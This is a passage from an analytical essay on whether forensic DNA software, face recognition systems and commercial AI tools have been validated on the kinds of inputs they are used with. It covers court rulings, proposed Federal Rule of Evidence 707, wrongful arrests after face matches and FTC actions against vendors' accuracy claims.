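In their 2020 ten-contributor study, Bauer, Butt, Hornyak and Perlin reported that TrueAllele was reliable on laboratory-made mixtures. Butt worked for a county crime laboratory in Ohio and the other three for Cybergenetics, so the study does not meet PCAST's standard of independence. Perlin, who was also the government's expert witness, had co-written seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies in evidence. Bove thought this mattered little because independent scientists had reviewed the papers anonymously. But reviewers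 seldom rerun experiments, so peer review does not replace independent testing.

The ten-person mixtures may also have been easier than Anderson's sample in one respect, if the person of interest left more DNA in them.

Perlin's 2014 study with Virginia's forensic laboratory found a false positive rate of 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 20,000. Perlin estimated an error rate of about 1 in 146 trillion for Anderson's sample. He inferred this figure from the size of the likelihood ratio, so it holds only if TrueAllele's model suits the sample.

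Stronger evidence came when Cybergenetics ran five other programs on the same data and each gave a likelihood ratio similar to TrueAllele's. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depended on one program's peculiarities, but it is not proof, because programs can share a mistaken assumption.

An earlier case was the 2016 trial of Oral Hillary in New York State for the murder of a 12-year-old boy. STRmix linked Hillary to DNA from under the boy's fingernails, while TrueAllele gave no statistical support for a match. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and he later acquitted Hillary.

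### Exclusion or cross-examination?

Sutton and Curiel disagreed less than their opposite outcomes suggest. Sutton found that the sample was inside the tested range and left arguments about the quality of the tests to the trial. He did not rule that a jury may hear a result from outside that range. Curiel found that prosecutors had failed to show that the sample was inside the range.

The two judges read the 31-laboratory study differently. Sutton cited it as evidence that STRmix had passed validation for contributors who supplied a small percentage of the DNA. Curiel described it as validating mixtures of up to five people when the person of interest supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. On Curiel's reading, the study would not have covered Gissantaner's sample.

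There are good reasons to let juries hear disputed results. Jurors often have to choose between experts, and published limits can lag behind what a laboratory has shown it can do. A strict cut-off would also exclude some accurate evidence, including evidence that clears people. Sutton noted that such software had helped to free wrongly convicted prisoners. The defence may also be able to run its own tests. In Anderson's case, it had the chance to use TrueAllele with about 27,000 other DNA profiles.

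But cross-examination can expose weaknesses only in tests that someone has done. If nobody has measured how often STRmix is wrong on six-person mixtures, neither lawyer can tell the jury the error rate, and jurors have only a ratio of 542 million and a warning. Curiel thought that even jurors who believed there were six contributors would find it hard to disregard such a number. He therefore also excluded it under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

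Cross-examination at trial also requires a trial. Anderson pleaded guilty after Brann's ruling, so no jury heard a challenge to the TrueAllele result.

In 2023, after Sutton's decision, the rule-makers also wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into the text of Rule 702. Furman (2026), writing as chair of the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, says in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that they did so partly because many courts had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight for the jury. After the change, Bove accepted that prosecutors had to meet this standard, but he applied it mostly to TrueAllele's general method and said little about the sample.

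Excluding a result is therefore the better default when the party offering it cannot show how the software performed on similar or harder samples. If the tests have been run but the court doesn't have the results, the judge should ask for them before deciding. Neff turned down the prosecutors' offer of more data, and Sutton reasonably said she should have accepted it. Once a court has relevant results, the jury can weigh competing views of how good they are.

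### Proposed Rule 707

Cross-examination also depends on having a witness who understands the system. In the DNA cases, lawyers could question analysts and developers, and Rule 702 clearly applied to those witnesses. It is unclear whether the rule applies to a witness who only ran a face recognition system and reports its output.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the version in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, a court may admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert only if it finds that the evidence meets Rule 702's four requirements. This applies when Rule 702 would cover the same evidence if a witness gave it. The rule would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

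Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supported the rule, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

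Commenters also disagreed about whether parties were already offering AI evidence without experts. One witness, whose statement is in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), had searched the case law and found no example involving a generative AI system's conclusions. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that it was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

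In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. It would also require notice to the other side.

The rule's draft note comes close to the forensic idea of validity as applied. According to Furman, the note advises courts to consider whether a system has been validated in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand" and whether its training data are representative enough to give accurate output for the population in the case. The validation question is more useful because representative training data cannot replace a test. The note also lists "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend, among the causes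 of unreliable output.

The committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. In June the committee above it also took no action and sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

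Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes another solution in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no rule now clearly stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Courts generally do not let witnesses repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and the existing exceptions would then help courts decide which of those statements to admit. The committee had doubted that the hearsay rule would apply, because the rule is meant to make the original speaker face cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

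## Do face recognition tests cover the images that police search with?

Face recognition tests mostly do not cover the images that police search with. Public tests have relied largely on sharp, front-facing portraits, while police often search with stills from surveillance video. Courts have had few chances to object, because police use face matches to decide whom to investigate, and the matches seldom reach a jury as evidence. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) point out that police often use face matches this way without telling the defendant or the defence lawyer, though some US courts have begun to require disclosure.

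### How a one-to-many search works

In a one-to-many search, software compares a probe image with every photograph in a database, called the gallery. It turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the software rates the faces as more alike. The deployer decides whether the software returns every photograph above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. A reviewer looks through this candidate list and picks one person or nobody. Anyone the reviewer picks becomes an investigative lead.

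In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) reconstruct one such search from court papers in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a lawsuit over the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face match. (One of them, Michael King, wrote an expert report for the case.) A surveillance camera recorded a theft, and three stills taken from the video had few pixels on the face. The Michigan State Police analyst noted that the image used for the search was poor, but the search still went ahead against about 49 million driving licence, identity card and arrest photographs.

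Two programs, from Rank One Computing and NEC, each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Robert Williams came ninth on the Rank One list. The NEC list did not include him, and neither list included his current licence photograph, although it was in the gallery. The analyst saw several features in common with the probe image and chose Williams.

These results gave the analyst reason for doubt, because one program had ranked two photographs of Williams very differently and the other had rated hundreds of other people as more similar to the thief. Neither omission cleared Williams, since an old photograph can resemble a still more closely than a new one does, and the NEC program dated from 2011.

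The size of the gallery also matters. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two given photographs show the same person, testers report a false match rate per comparison. A search makes one comparison for each photograph in the gallery, so

$$\text{expected false matches} = \text{gallery size} \times \text{false match rate per comparison}$$

Cuellar and colleagues give face recognition a false positive rate of 0.0001 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for fingerprints and 1.01 per cent for firearms. The face recognition figure comes from one-to-one tests by NIST. If that rate held for every photograph in Michigan's gallery, a single search would produce about 49 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more true matches.

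### What NIST's tests used

NIST has tested face matching since the 1990s. In its traditional test, software compares a photograph of a face with a gallery of millions of portraits. By 2017, match rates for portraits could exceed 99 per cent in some applications. Merino and colleagues cite NIST's 2019 report on one-to-many search as showing near-perfect accuracy when the photograph and the gallery images are both good. Vendors like to advertise such high scores.

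In 2017, NIST published a test closer to police work. It ran 36 prototype programs from 16 suppliers on 109 hours of video in which people looked at their phones, wore hats or turned away from the camera. Even the more accurate programs identified between about 60 per cent and more than 99 per cent of people, depending on the quality of the video and how well the program handled the scene. NIST also limited the galleries to 48,000 people because poor images make large galleries harder to search, while Michigan's gallery held about a thousand times as many photographs.

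Those programs are old, so the 60 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to current software. The New York police department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), records a revision in November 2023 to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology". A deployer still needs to know whether testers measured that improvement on portraits or on images like stills from shop cameras.

### What poor images do to the software

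Researchers can't easily photograph thousands of people at every level of blur, so Cuellar and colleagues used a program called StyleGAN3 to generate 50,000 realistic faces of people who do not exist. From these they drew a gallery of 167 that roughly matched the US population by race and gender. They then searched it with 167 probe images, 83 with a counterpart in the gallery and 84 without. They repeated the procedure 256 times with new samples.

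The researchers degraded the probe images by changing the contrast, brightness, motion blur, angle of the face or resolution, one at a time. For the lowest resolution, they shrank an image to 1 per cent of its original scale and then enlarged it. The matching software, a leading open-source model called ArcFace, returned every gallery face that passed a fixed threshold.

Misses increased as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False positives were much rarer. Their highest rate was about one-twentieth of the highest miss rate, and they mostly peaked near the original image quality. According to the researchers, a degraded face scores lower against everybody, so fewer strangers pass the threshold. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions and could produce many false positives.

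Black women tended to have the most false positives and white men the fewest, while Black and Asian women had the most misses. As image quality got worse, the gap between groups narrowed for false positives and widened for misses.

Fewer false positives from blurred probe images do not show that those images are safe to use. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since Merino and colleagues write in the discussion section that both kinds of error increase with degradation. They also cite earlier research in which blur and very low resolution increased false positives in one-to-many searches.

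The threshold also matters, because a search can reject strangers with low scores only if the deployer uses one. The Michigan programs each returned 243 candidates. A fixed-length list fills up however low the scores are, as in the National Physical Laboratory's searches without a threshold. When the software misses the right person, the reviewer's only correct choice is to pick nobody.

Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition is substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions and for the worst-affected groups, but their experiment can't establish this for police searches. Michigan's gallery was nearly 300,000 times the size of theirs, and each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. Surveillance stills also tend to be dark, blurred and badly angled at once, a combination the researchers left for future work. However,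 they made the software process images in which it could not detect a face, and a system that rejected those images might do better.

### Can a human reviewer rescue a poor image?

Police guidance relies heavily on the person who reviews the candidate list. According to Merino and colleagues, the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents large US police forces, calls this review "arguably the most important" step. Merino and colleagues tested how well people do it as image resolution falls.

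The researchers took arrest photographs of Black and white men, facing forward in even light, and made 320 pairs, half showing the same man and half showing two different men. They chose pairs that were difficult for ArcFace, because a candidate list consists of people the software has already rated as similar. They kept one photograph in each pair sharp and reduced the resolution of the other until 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels separated the centres of the pupils. A US forensic standards body advises that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes.

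One hundred students and university employees with no training for the task had 15 seconds to decide whether each pair showed the same man. They could answer yes, probably yes, unsure, probably not or no. The researchers scored certainty as 1 for a plain yes or no, 0.5 for a "probably" and 0 for "unsure".

| Pixels between the pupils | People's accuracy | People's certainty | ArcFace's accuracy |
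|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Between 30 and 10 pixels, people's accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points and their certainty by about 2. So when a reviewer says they are fairly sure, a detective learns little about whether the image was good enough to judge. "Unsure" never counted as a correct answer, which helps explain why the score at 5 pixels, 35.9 per cent, was lower than guessing would give.

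Down to 10 pixels, the software did far better than people, even on pairs picked because they were hard for it, so the reviewers in this experiment would have been correcting a system that was right more often than they were. At 5 pixels, people did better than ArcFace, but both did badly. ArcFace accepted about two-thirds of the pairs that showed different men and less than a fifth of the pairs that showed the same man. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 32 pairs of each kind, but they run opposite to the results of Cuellar and colleagues, who found that false positives fell with software of the same type.

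ArcFace's good results at 10 pixels came from one-to-one comparisons of evenly lit, forward-facing photographs in which only the resolution changed. They do not show that 10 pixels are enough for a police search, where a surveillance still with the same number of pixels may also be blurred or taken from above.

At 30 pixels, participants correctly rejected 68.2 per cent of pairs showing different men. If a reviewer with that accuracy judged ten wrong candidates independently, the chance of rejecting all ten would be 0.682 to the power of 10, or about 2 per cent. Real reviewers compare candidates with each other and may reject them all more often than this, but a reviewer who rejects about two in three wrong candidates is a weak safeguard against false matches when the list is long.

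Police reviewers usually have some training, which these participants lacked. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier study by Norell and colleagues that compared 17 forensic experts with 50 students, using stills from surveillance footage. Even the experts' accuracy dropped from 94–99 per cent on the best images to 45–54 per cent on the worst. But their certainty closely followed image quality, so training may help reviewers recognise when to give no answer.

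Having several people judge a pair separately and combining their answers also makes the result significantly more accurate. Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police do this.

### Edited photographs and a picture of an actor

Both experiments at least used a picture of the person being searched for. Police have also searched with pictures that were partly or entirely of someone else.

In April 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man reportedly stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and highly pixelated, and the police department's search returned no useful matches. According to *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a report by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, detectives thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead.

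The software may have worked perfectly in that second search, but it was searching for people who resembled Harrelson, because a detective had judged that the thief looked like the actor. The thief and a candidate can both resemble Harrelson without looking much like each other. A false positive rate measured on photographs of the wanted person therefore does not apply to such a search, however good the photograph of the actor is. The second search also added another chance of a false match, which an error rate measured on single searches does not include.

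Garvie spent more than two years in litigation before the New York police gave her 3,700 pages about how they edited photographs before searching with them, according to FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*. Cuellar and colleagues cite another case, documented in her later work, in which an officer pasted facial features from high-resolution pictures onto a poor photograph of a suspect before running a search.

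This kind of editing can make an image appear to meet the conditions the software was tested under. The edited face may be sharp, bright and large enough to pass any image-quality check. But enlarging a low-resolution picture cannot fully recover lost detail, so if a blurred face now has a sharp nose, the nose must have come from another source. The software then matches on that nose as well as on what remains of the suspect's face.

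Edits also make searches hard to audit. In 2022 the inspector general for the New York police reported being unable to audit the department's searches, partly because staff altered the images investigators submitted, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. To tell whether a search fell within tested conditions, an auditor needs the original image, the edited one and a record of the changes.

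### Does it matter, if a search only produces a lead?

Police departments reply that a face search is only a starting point. New York's police told FOX 5 NY that leads from the searches helped them identify murderers, rapists, burglars and missing people. In August 2025 they said they do not use the technology to make arrests or to establish probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*. The department's policy describes searches as one tool alongside human analysis and further investigation.

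On this view, a match is like an anonymous tip. Nobody measures how often tipsters are wrong, because detectives check tips before acting on them. Merino and colleagues largely agree, and argue that critics who blame only the software for wrongful arrests misunderstand how police are meant to use it.

This is a good answer only if police reliably do the checking, and they have not always done so. Merino and colleagues counted at least seven known wrongful arrests after face searches, and in these cases police often failed to check alibis or collect key evidence. Cuellar and colleagues cite a press investigation that found officers treating results as definitive, in one instance calling an unverified match a "100% match".

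A more recent case shows how little checking some leads receive. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using face recognition to investigate a public lewdness complaint in Manhattan. He is 6 feet 2 and says the man they wanted was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, says prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dropped.

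The two Williams cases involve different failures. In Detroit, the documents show that the analyst recognised the probe image as poor but searched with it anyway. In New York, the documented failure came after the search, and a better photograph might not have prevented it. Measuring his height would have cast doubt on the match whatever the quality of the image. Stricter rules on image quality would therefore prevent only some wrongful arrests, and police also need to be required to find independent evidence.

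That evidence has to be independent of the suspect's face. A face search compares the probe image with thousands or millions of faces and returns the closest matches. If police then show a witness a photograph of the lead, the witness may identify him because of that same resemblance, so the identification adds less evidence than it appears to. Height, location records and alibis are better checks because the software did not use them to select him.

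The comparison with an anonymous tip is also limited, because detectives know that a tipster may be lying or mistaken but are more likely to trust a ranked list from a program with a reputation for 99 per cent accuracy. A search for leads can reasonably meet a lower standard of proof than evidence for a jury, but detectives still need a rough idea of how often leads from similar images turn out to be right, so that they can decide how much further evidence to demand. If the program hasn't been tested on that kind of image, they have no basis for judging how strong the lead is.

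New York's inspector general addressed the subject again in a report published on 17 November 2026, which included a letter from the Legal Aid Society about Trevis Williams's arrest. The Chief reports that the inspector general found that the police had largely complied with the city's 2020 law on disclosing surveillance technology, but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The department said it was reviewing the findings.

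The Legal Aid Society (2025) asked for an investigation in August 2025, alleging that the police were breaking their own rules on face recognition. The request followed news reports about the city fire department's use of the technology and a New Yorker's wrongful arrest after a false match.

The society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count without knowing how many searches the police ran and how many of the resulting leads were wrong. To learn whether poor images were to blame, an auditor would also need the probe image from each search, including those that led to no arrest.

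## Do vendors market AI tools beyond what they tested?

Some vendors have advertised accuracy figures that their tests did not support, and others have quoted figures without showing anyone a test. Most of the cases below come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. The companies in the FTC cases settled, so no court decided whether the accusations were true. The accusations are easiest to judge where someone had already published test results that a reader could compare with the advertisement.

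### A student project sold as a general detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that predicts whether a person or an AI program wrote a piece of text. Marketers and students pasted in their writing, and the tool highlighted each sentence in red, orange or green. By October 2023, Workado was advertising 98.3 per cent accuracy on its website. It also advertised that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". Each of those flags is an error that an accuracy figure should count.

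According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), Workado's tool used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The FTC says Workado had not tested the model on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

| | What Workado advertised | What the students had done |
|---|---|---|
| Text used in training | Blog posts, Wikipedia entries, essays and more | Research abstracts |
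| AI programs covered | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others | ChatGPT |
| Accuracy | 98.3%, for any kind of text | About 98% on research abstracts, at best 74.5% on non-academic text |

In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students Sivesind and Winje reported 98.2 per cent accuracy for the academic detector and labelled the figure "in-domain", meaning that the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. They had also tested the model on other writing and posted the results online, so Workado could have found the lower figure without running its own test.

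On non-academic text, the model caught only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written passages. When the FTC announced the case, it called 53 per cent the accuracy rate, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That was too harsh. Accuracy also counts the human texts that a detector correctly clears, and on that measure the model's best result was 74.5 per cent. Suppose both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, and let *x* be the percentage of human texts that the model cleared. Then

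$$\frac{53.2 + x}{2} = 74.5$$

so *x* is 95.8, whereas a coin toss would clear only 50 per cent. In such a test, about 93 per cent of the texts the model flagged would really be AI-written, but so would about a third of the texts it cleared. A red result would have told a customer a good deal and a green one much less.

The students' project also included a detector trained on both Wikipedia introductions and research abstracts. They scored it on F1, which combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. It reached 0.997 on the Wikipedia text but only 0.829 on the abstracts, so training on both kinds of text did not make it equally good at both. Neither score measures how well it would detect AI-written marketing copy.

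The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company may now advertise how well its detectors work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence", which it must keep. Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop. The FTC drafted a letter for the company to send to customers, which includes the line "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

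### "Zero bias" and "all weapons"

Workado's figure would have been about right if the advertisement had said it applied only to research abstracts. Some vendors have made claims so broad that hardly any test could support them.

The FTC accused IntelliVision, a face recognition company, of claiming without evidence that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and zero gender or racial bias. IntelliVision had submitted the software to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth, according to the FTC. In December 2023 the software also ranked outside the top 100 on false non-match rate, which is how often a program fails to match two photographs of the same person. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, cited that ranking as grounds for the charge.

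The ranking is good evidence that the software was not among the best, but a program outside the top 100 may still make few errors if the leading programs are similarly accurate. The claim of zero bias is harder to defend, because a test can at most show that error rates for two groups differ by less than some amount.

IntelliVision also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The company also said that nobody could fool its software with a photograph or video of a face, and the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this too.

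A vendor with NIST results from 2019, 2022 and 2023 could also quote the best result while selling a different version of its software. The FTC's case against IntelliVision did not depend on this, but a buyer who sees a NIST ranking in a brochure should ask which version was ranked.

The claim about weapons came from Evolv, a Massachusetts company whose Express scanners screen people at schools and other venues. In November 2024, the FTC accused it of deceptively advertising that the scanners would detect all weapons. Ferguson explains that the scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to judge the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. Evolv told customers that visitors could walk through without emptying their pockets or taking off their coats. The FTC alleged that at average sensitivity settings the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably. It also said,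 in a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, that the scanners detect only metal. If so, they can't detect a weapon with no metal in it at any setting.

As with the match threshold in a face search, a scanner setting that catches more weapons will also stop more people carrying laptops. The FTC cited a seven-inch knife that a scanner missed and a false alarm rate of 50 per cent. A vendor's advertised promise to find every weapon and keep the queue moving is credible only if the vendor has measured both at the same setting.

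Schools can't tell from their own records how well the scanners work. NBC Chicago reported that a district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools, and that the district's data showed the scanners had found five knives and repeatedly raised alarms over harmless objects such as laptops. A knife that passes through unnoticed usually leaves no record, so somebody has to carry test weapons through the scanners to estimate the miss rate.

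Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products and had objected only to past marketing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The FTC's case was about advertising, but its allegation that the scanners do not reliably detect guns and knives also concerns how well they work. Evolv said it had always encouraged customers to test technologies independently, and it agreed to let some school customers cancel their contracts.

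### Error rates that outsiders could not check

For Workado and IntelliVision, published test results contradicted the advertisements. Other vendors have quoted very precise figures that outsiders had no means of checking.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts and summarises clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). A hallucination here is incorrect or misleading output. Pieces advertised a critical hallucination rate below 0.001 per cent and a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal,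 so a hospital would need to know how Pieces distinguished critical hallucinations from severe ones.

Establishing a rate that low requires a very large test. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, they would have to check about 300,000 and find no severe errors. They would also have to compare each summary with the patient's records, because a well-written summary can still contain an invented fact. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to sample from, but checking them would have been expensive.

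The attorney general alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate". This is a weaker accusation than the FTC's against Workado, which cited a measured figure of 74.5 per cent. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces paid no money. Under the agreement, Pieces must either disclose what its advertised metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Disclosure would let a hospital test the claim itself, but only an audit would produce evidence that the claim is true.

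Cybercheck, a system sold to police, gives an accuracy figure in each report. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, says the system can work out where a suspect was at a given time from public data on the internet. According to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), a defence lawyer in a murder case in Akron, Ohio, found that one report placed the suspect at the scene on the wrong date, with a stated accuracy of 93.13 per cent. The shooting took place on 2 August 2020, but a police employee had apparently typed in 20 August. A second report gave the right date and was otherwise identical, including the time of day, the wireless devices and the accuracy figure.

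Global Intelligence stood by both reports and told Wired that the same device is often at the same location on different dates. The suspect later pleaded guilty, but even if he was there on the night of the shooting, that does not explain how a visit 18 days later could have matched the first in every detail.

Nobody can reconstruct where the 93.13 per cent came from, because Cybercheck does not record where it gets its data or how it calculates its accuracy rates, according to testimony by the company's founder, Adam Mosher. He also testified in 2022 that only one of about 2,900 searches since January 2021 had placed a person in the wrong location. In a Texas murder case, Cybercheck reported 97.25 per cent accuracy. If such figures are probabilities and these two are typical, between about 80 and 200 of the 2,900 searches should have been wrong. Either the figures are not probabilities,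 or Mosher's count missed most of the errors, a weakness it would share with the FBI's figure of one fingerprint error in 11 million.

Several police customers reported bad leads from Cybercheck. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation submitted more than a dozen cases under a $30,000 trial contract, and an email provider told the bureau that an email address in one report had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, detectives visited a home where Cybercheck had located a router, but the resident of more than 20 years said there had never been a router by that name. A Mississippi analyst called the information she received on a missing child "completely false". But Aurora's police also said Cybercheck had helped in two of five cases, and a prosecutor in Akron's county said detectives had independently found some of the same information. Police had used Cybercheck about 24,000 times by late 2022,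 so these anecdotes aren't enough to estimate its error rate.

Global Intelligence told Wired that analysts working with the police manually replicate Cybercheck's findings, and that cases go ahead only on evidence the police have verified. In Texas, verification failed because nobody could find the printer that had supposedly detected the suspect's device. Prosecutors there dropped the report partway through a hearing on whether it was admissible, and Akron prosecutors withdrew theirs two days before a similar hearing. A New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown it to be reliable, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*. But in two Ohio murder trials, the defence did not challenge the reports, and the juries convicted.

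### Contracts that disclaim accuracy

A vendor can also advertise an accuracy figure that it doesn't guarantee in the contract. In 2016 Clare Garvie and two colleagues at Georgetown reported that the face recognition company FaceFirst advertised 95 per cent accuracy but disclaimed liability for failing to reach it in a contract with a public agency in San Diego. The example is old, but it shows why a buyer should compare a vendor's advertising with its contract.

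In a lawsuit against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC (2023) alleged that the chain accepted a disclaimer of this kind and then did no testing of its own. Rite Aid had used face recognition to spot customers it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other crimes. The system compared everyone who entered certain stores with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and sent an alert to staff phones when it found a match. In its contract, the first vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability of the product". Rite Aid did not ask this vendor for test results, did not measure false alarms during its pilot, and received no evidence of accuracy from its second vendor either.

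Rite Aid had rules for its watchlist photographs. The face had to be evenly lit and turned squarely to the camera, without glasses and with a neutral expression. These rules covered a small part of an operating envelope in terms that a shop employee could check. The FTC alleged that staff regularly broke them by adding blurred and badly lit images. The chain told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". One employee told a vendor that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. A single bad photograph could harm many people because the software compared it with every customer. One caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day that staff added it, and it carried an instruction to contact the police.

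The FTC could find many of the errors without knowing who the customers were. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 2,000 alerts followed an alert for the same watchlist entry in a distant store too soon for one person to have plausibly caused both. One photograph from a store in the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of these, and every outcome they recorded was "Bad Match". Rite Aid could have compared the times and locations of its own alerts in the same way at any point. This check would miss a false match with a customer who was in the same city as the person on the watchlist.

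Even with these records, nobody can say what share of Rite Aid's alerts were wrong, because staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts in that period. Company policy required them to record one. Staff generally did not see the software's confidence scores either, so they could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a photograph that staff described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

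Rite Aid replied that it had used the technology in only a small group of stores and had stopped more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The FTC did not accuse Rite Aid's vendors of false advertising, and the first vendor had openly told Rite Aid that it did not vouch for the software's accuracy. That gave Rite Aid a reason to measure the accuracy before asking staff to confront customers.

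### How common is overclaiming?

These cases cannot show how common overclaiming is, because regulators don't choose companies at random. They can act most easily when a company advertises a specific number and a published test contradicts it. A vendor that makes vague promises or keeps its test results private is harder to pursue, so the cases probably miss some of the worst marketing as well as all of the honest marketing. To estimate how often vendors overclaim, researchers would have to draw a random sample of AI products and compare each product's advertising with its test results, counting separately the products whose vendors would not share any.

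A lack of enforcement is not evidence that a claim is sound, either. Workado advertised the 98 per cent figure until about June 2024, and the FTC announced its case in April 2025. Anyone who relied on regulators to spot the problem would have used the detector on marketing copy for months, even though the students' contrary results were already online.

Some developers do state their tools' limits. The students behind Workado's model named the detector after academic text, described its training data, and published the results on which it did badly. Workado put its own brand on the model without repeating those limits, so a customer who saw only its website could not have known that they had been published. Rite Aid's first vendor warned the chain that "Without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful." Rite Aid turned the warning into a written policy, but the software still accepted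 the blurred photographs that staff uploaded.

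## How can the operating envelope be written so that an input can be checked against it?

A limit in an operating envelope is useful only if someone can measure, at the time of use, whether an input meets it. Rite Aid's first vendor told the chain that it needed "good quality photos", but two employees could disagree about whether a photograph was good enough, with no way to settle it. Software could check a limit such as at least 64 pixels between the centres of the eyes before accepting the photograph. Testers could also measure how often the system is wrong on photographs with 64 pixels between the eyes, which they can't do for "good quality".

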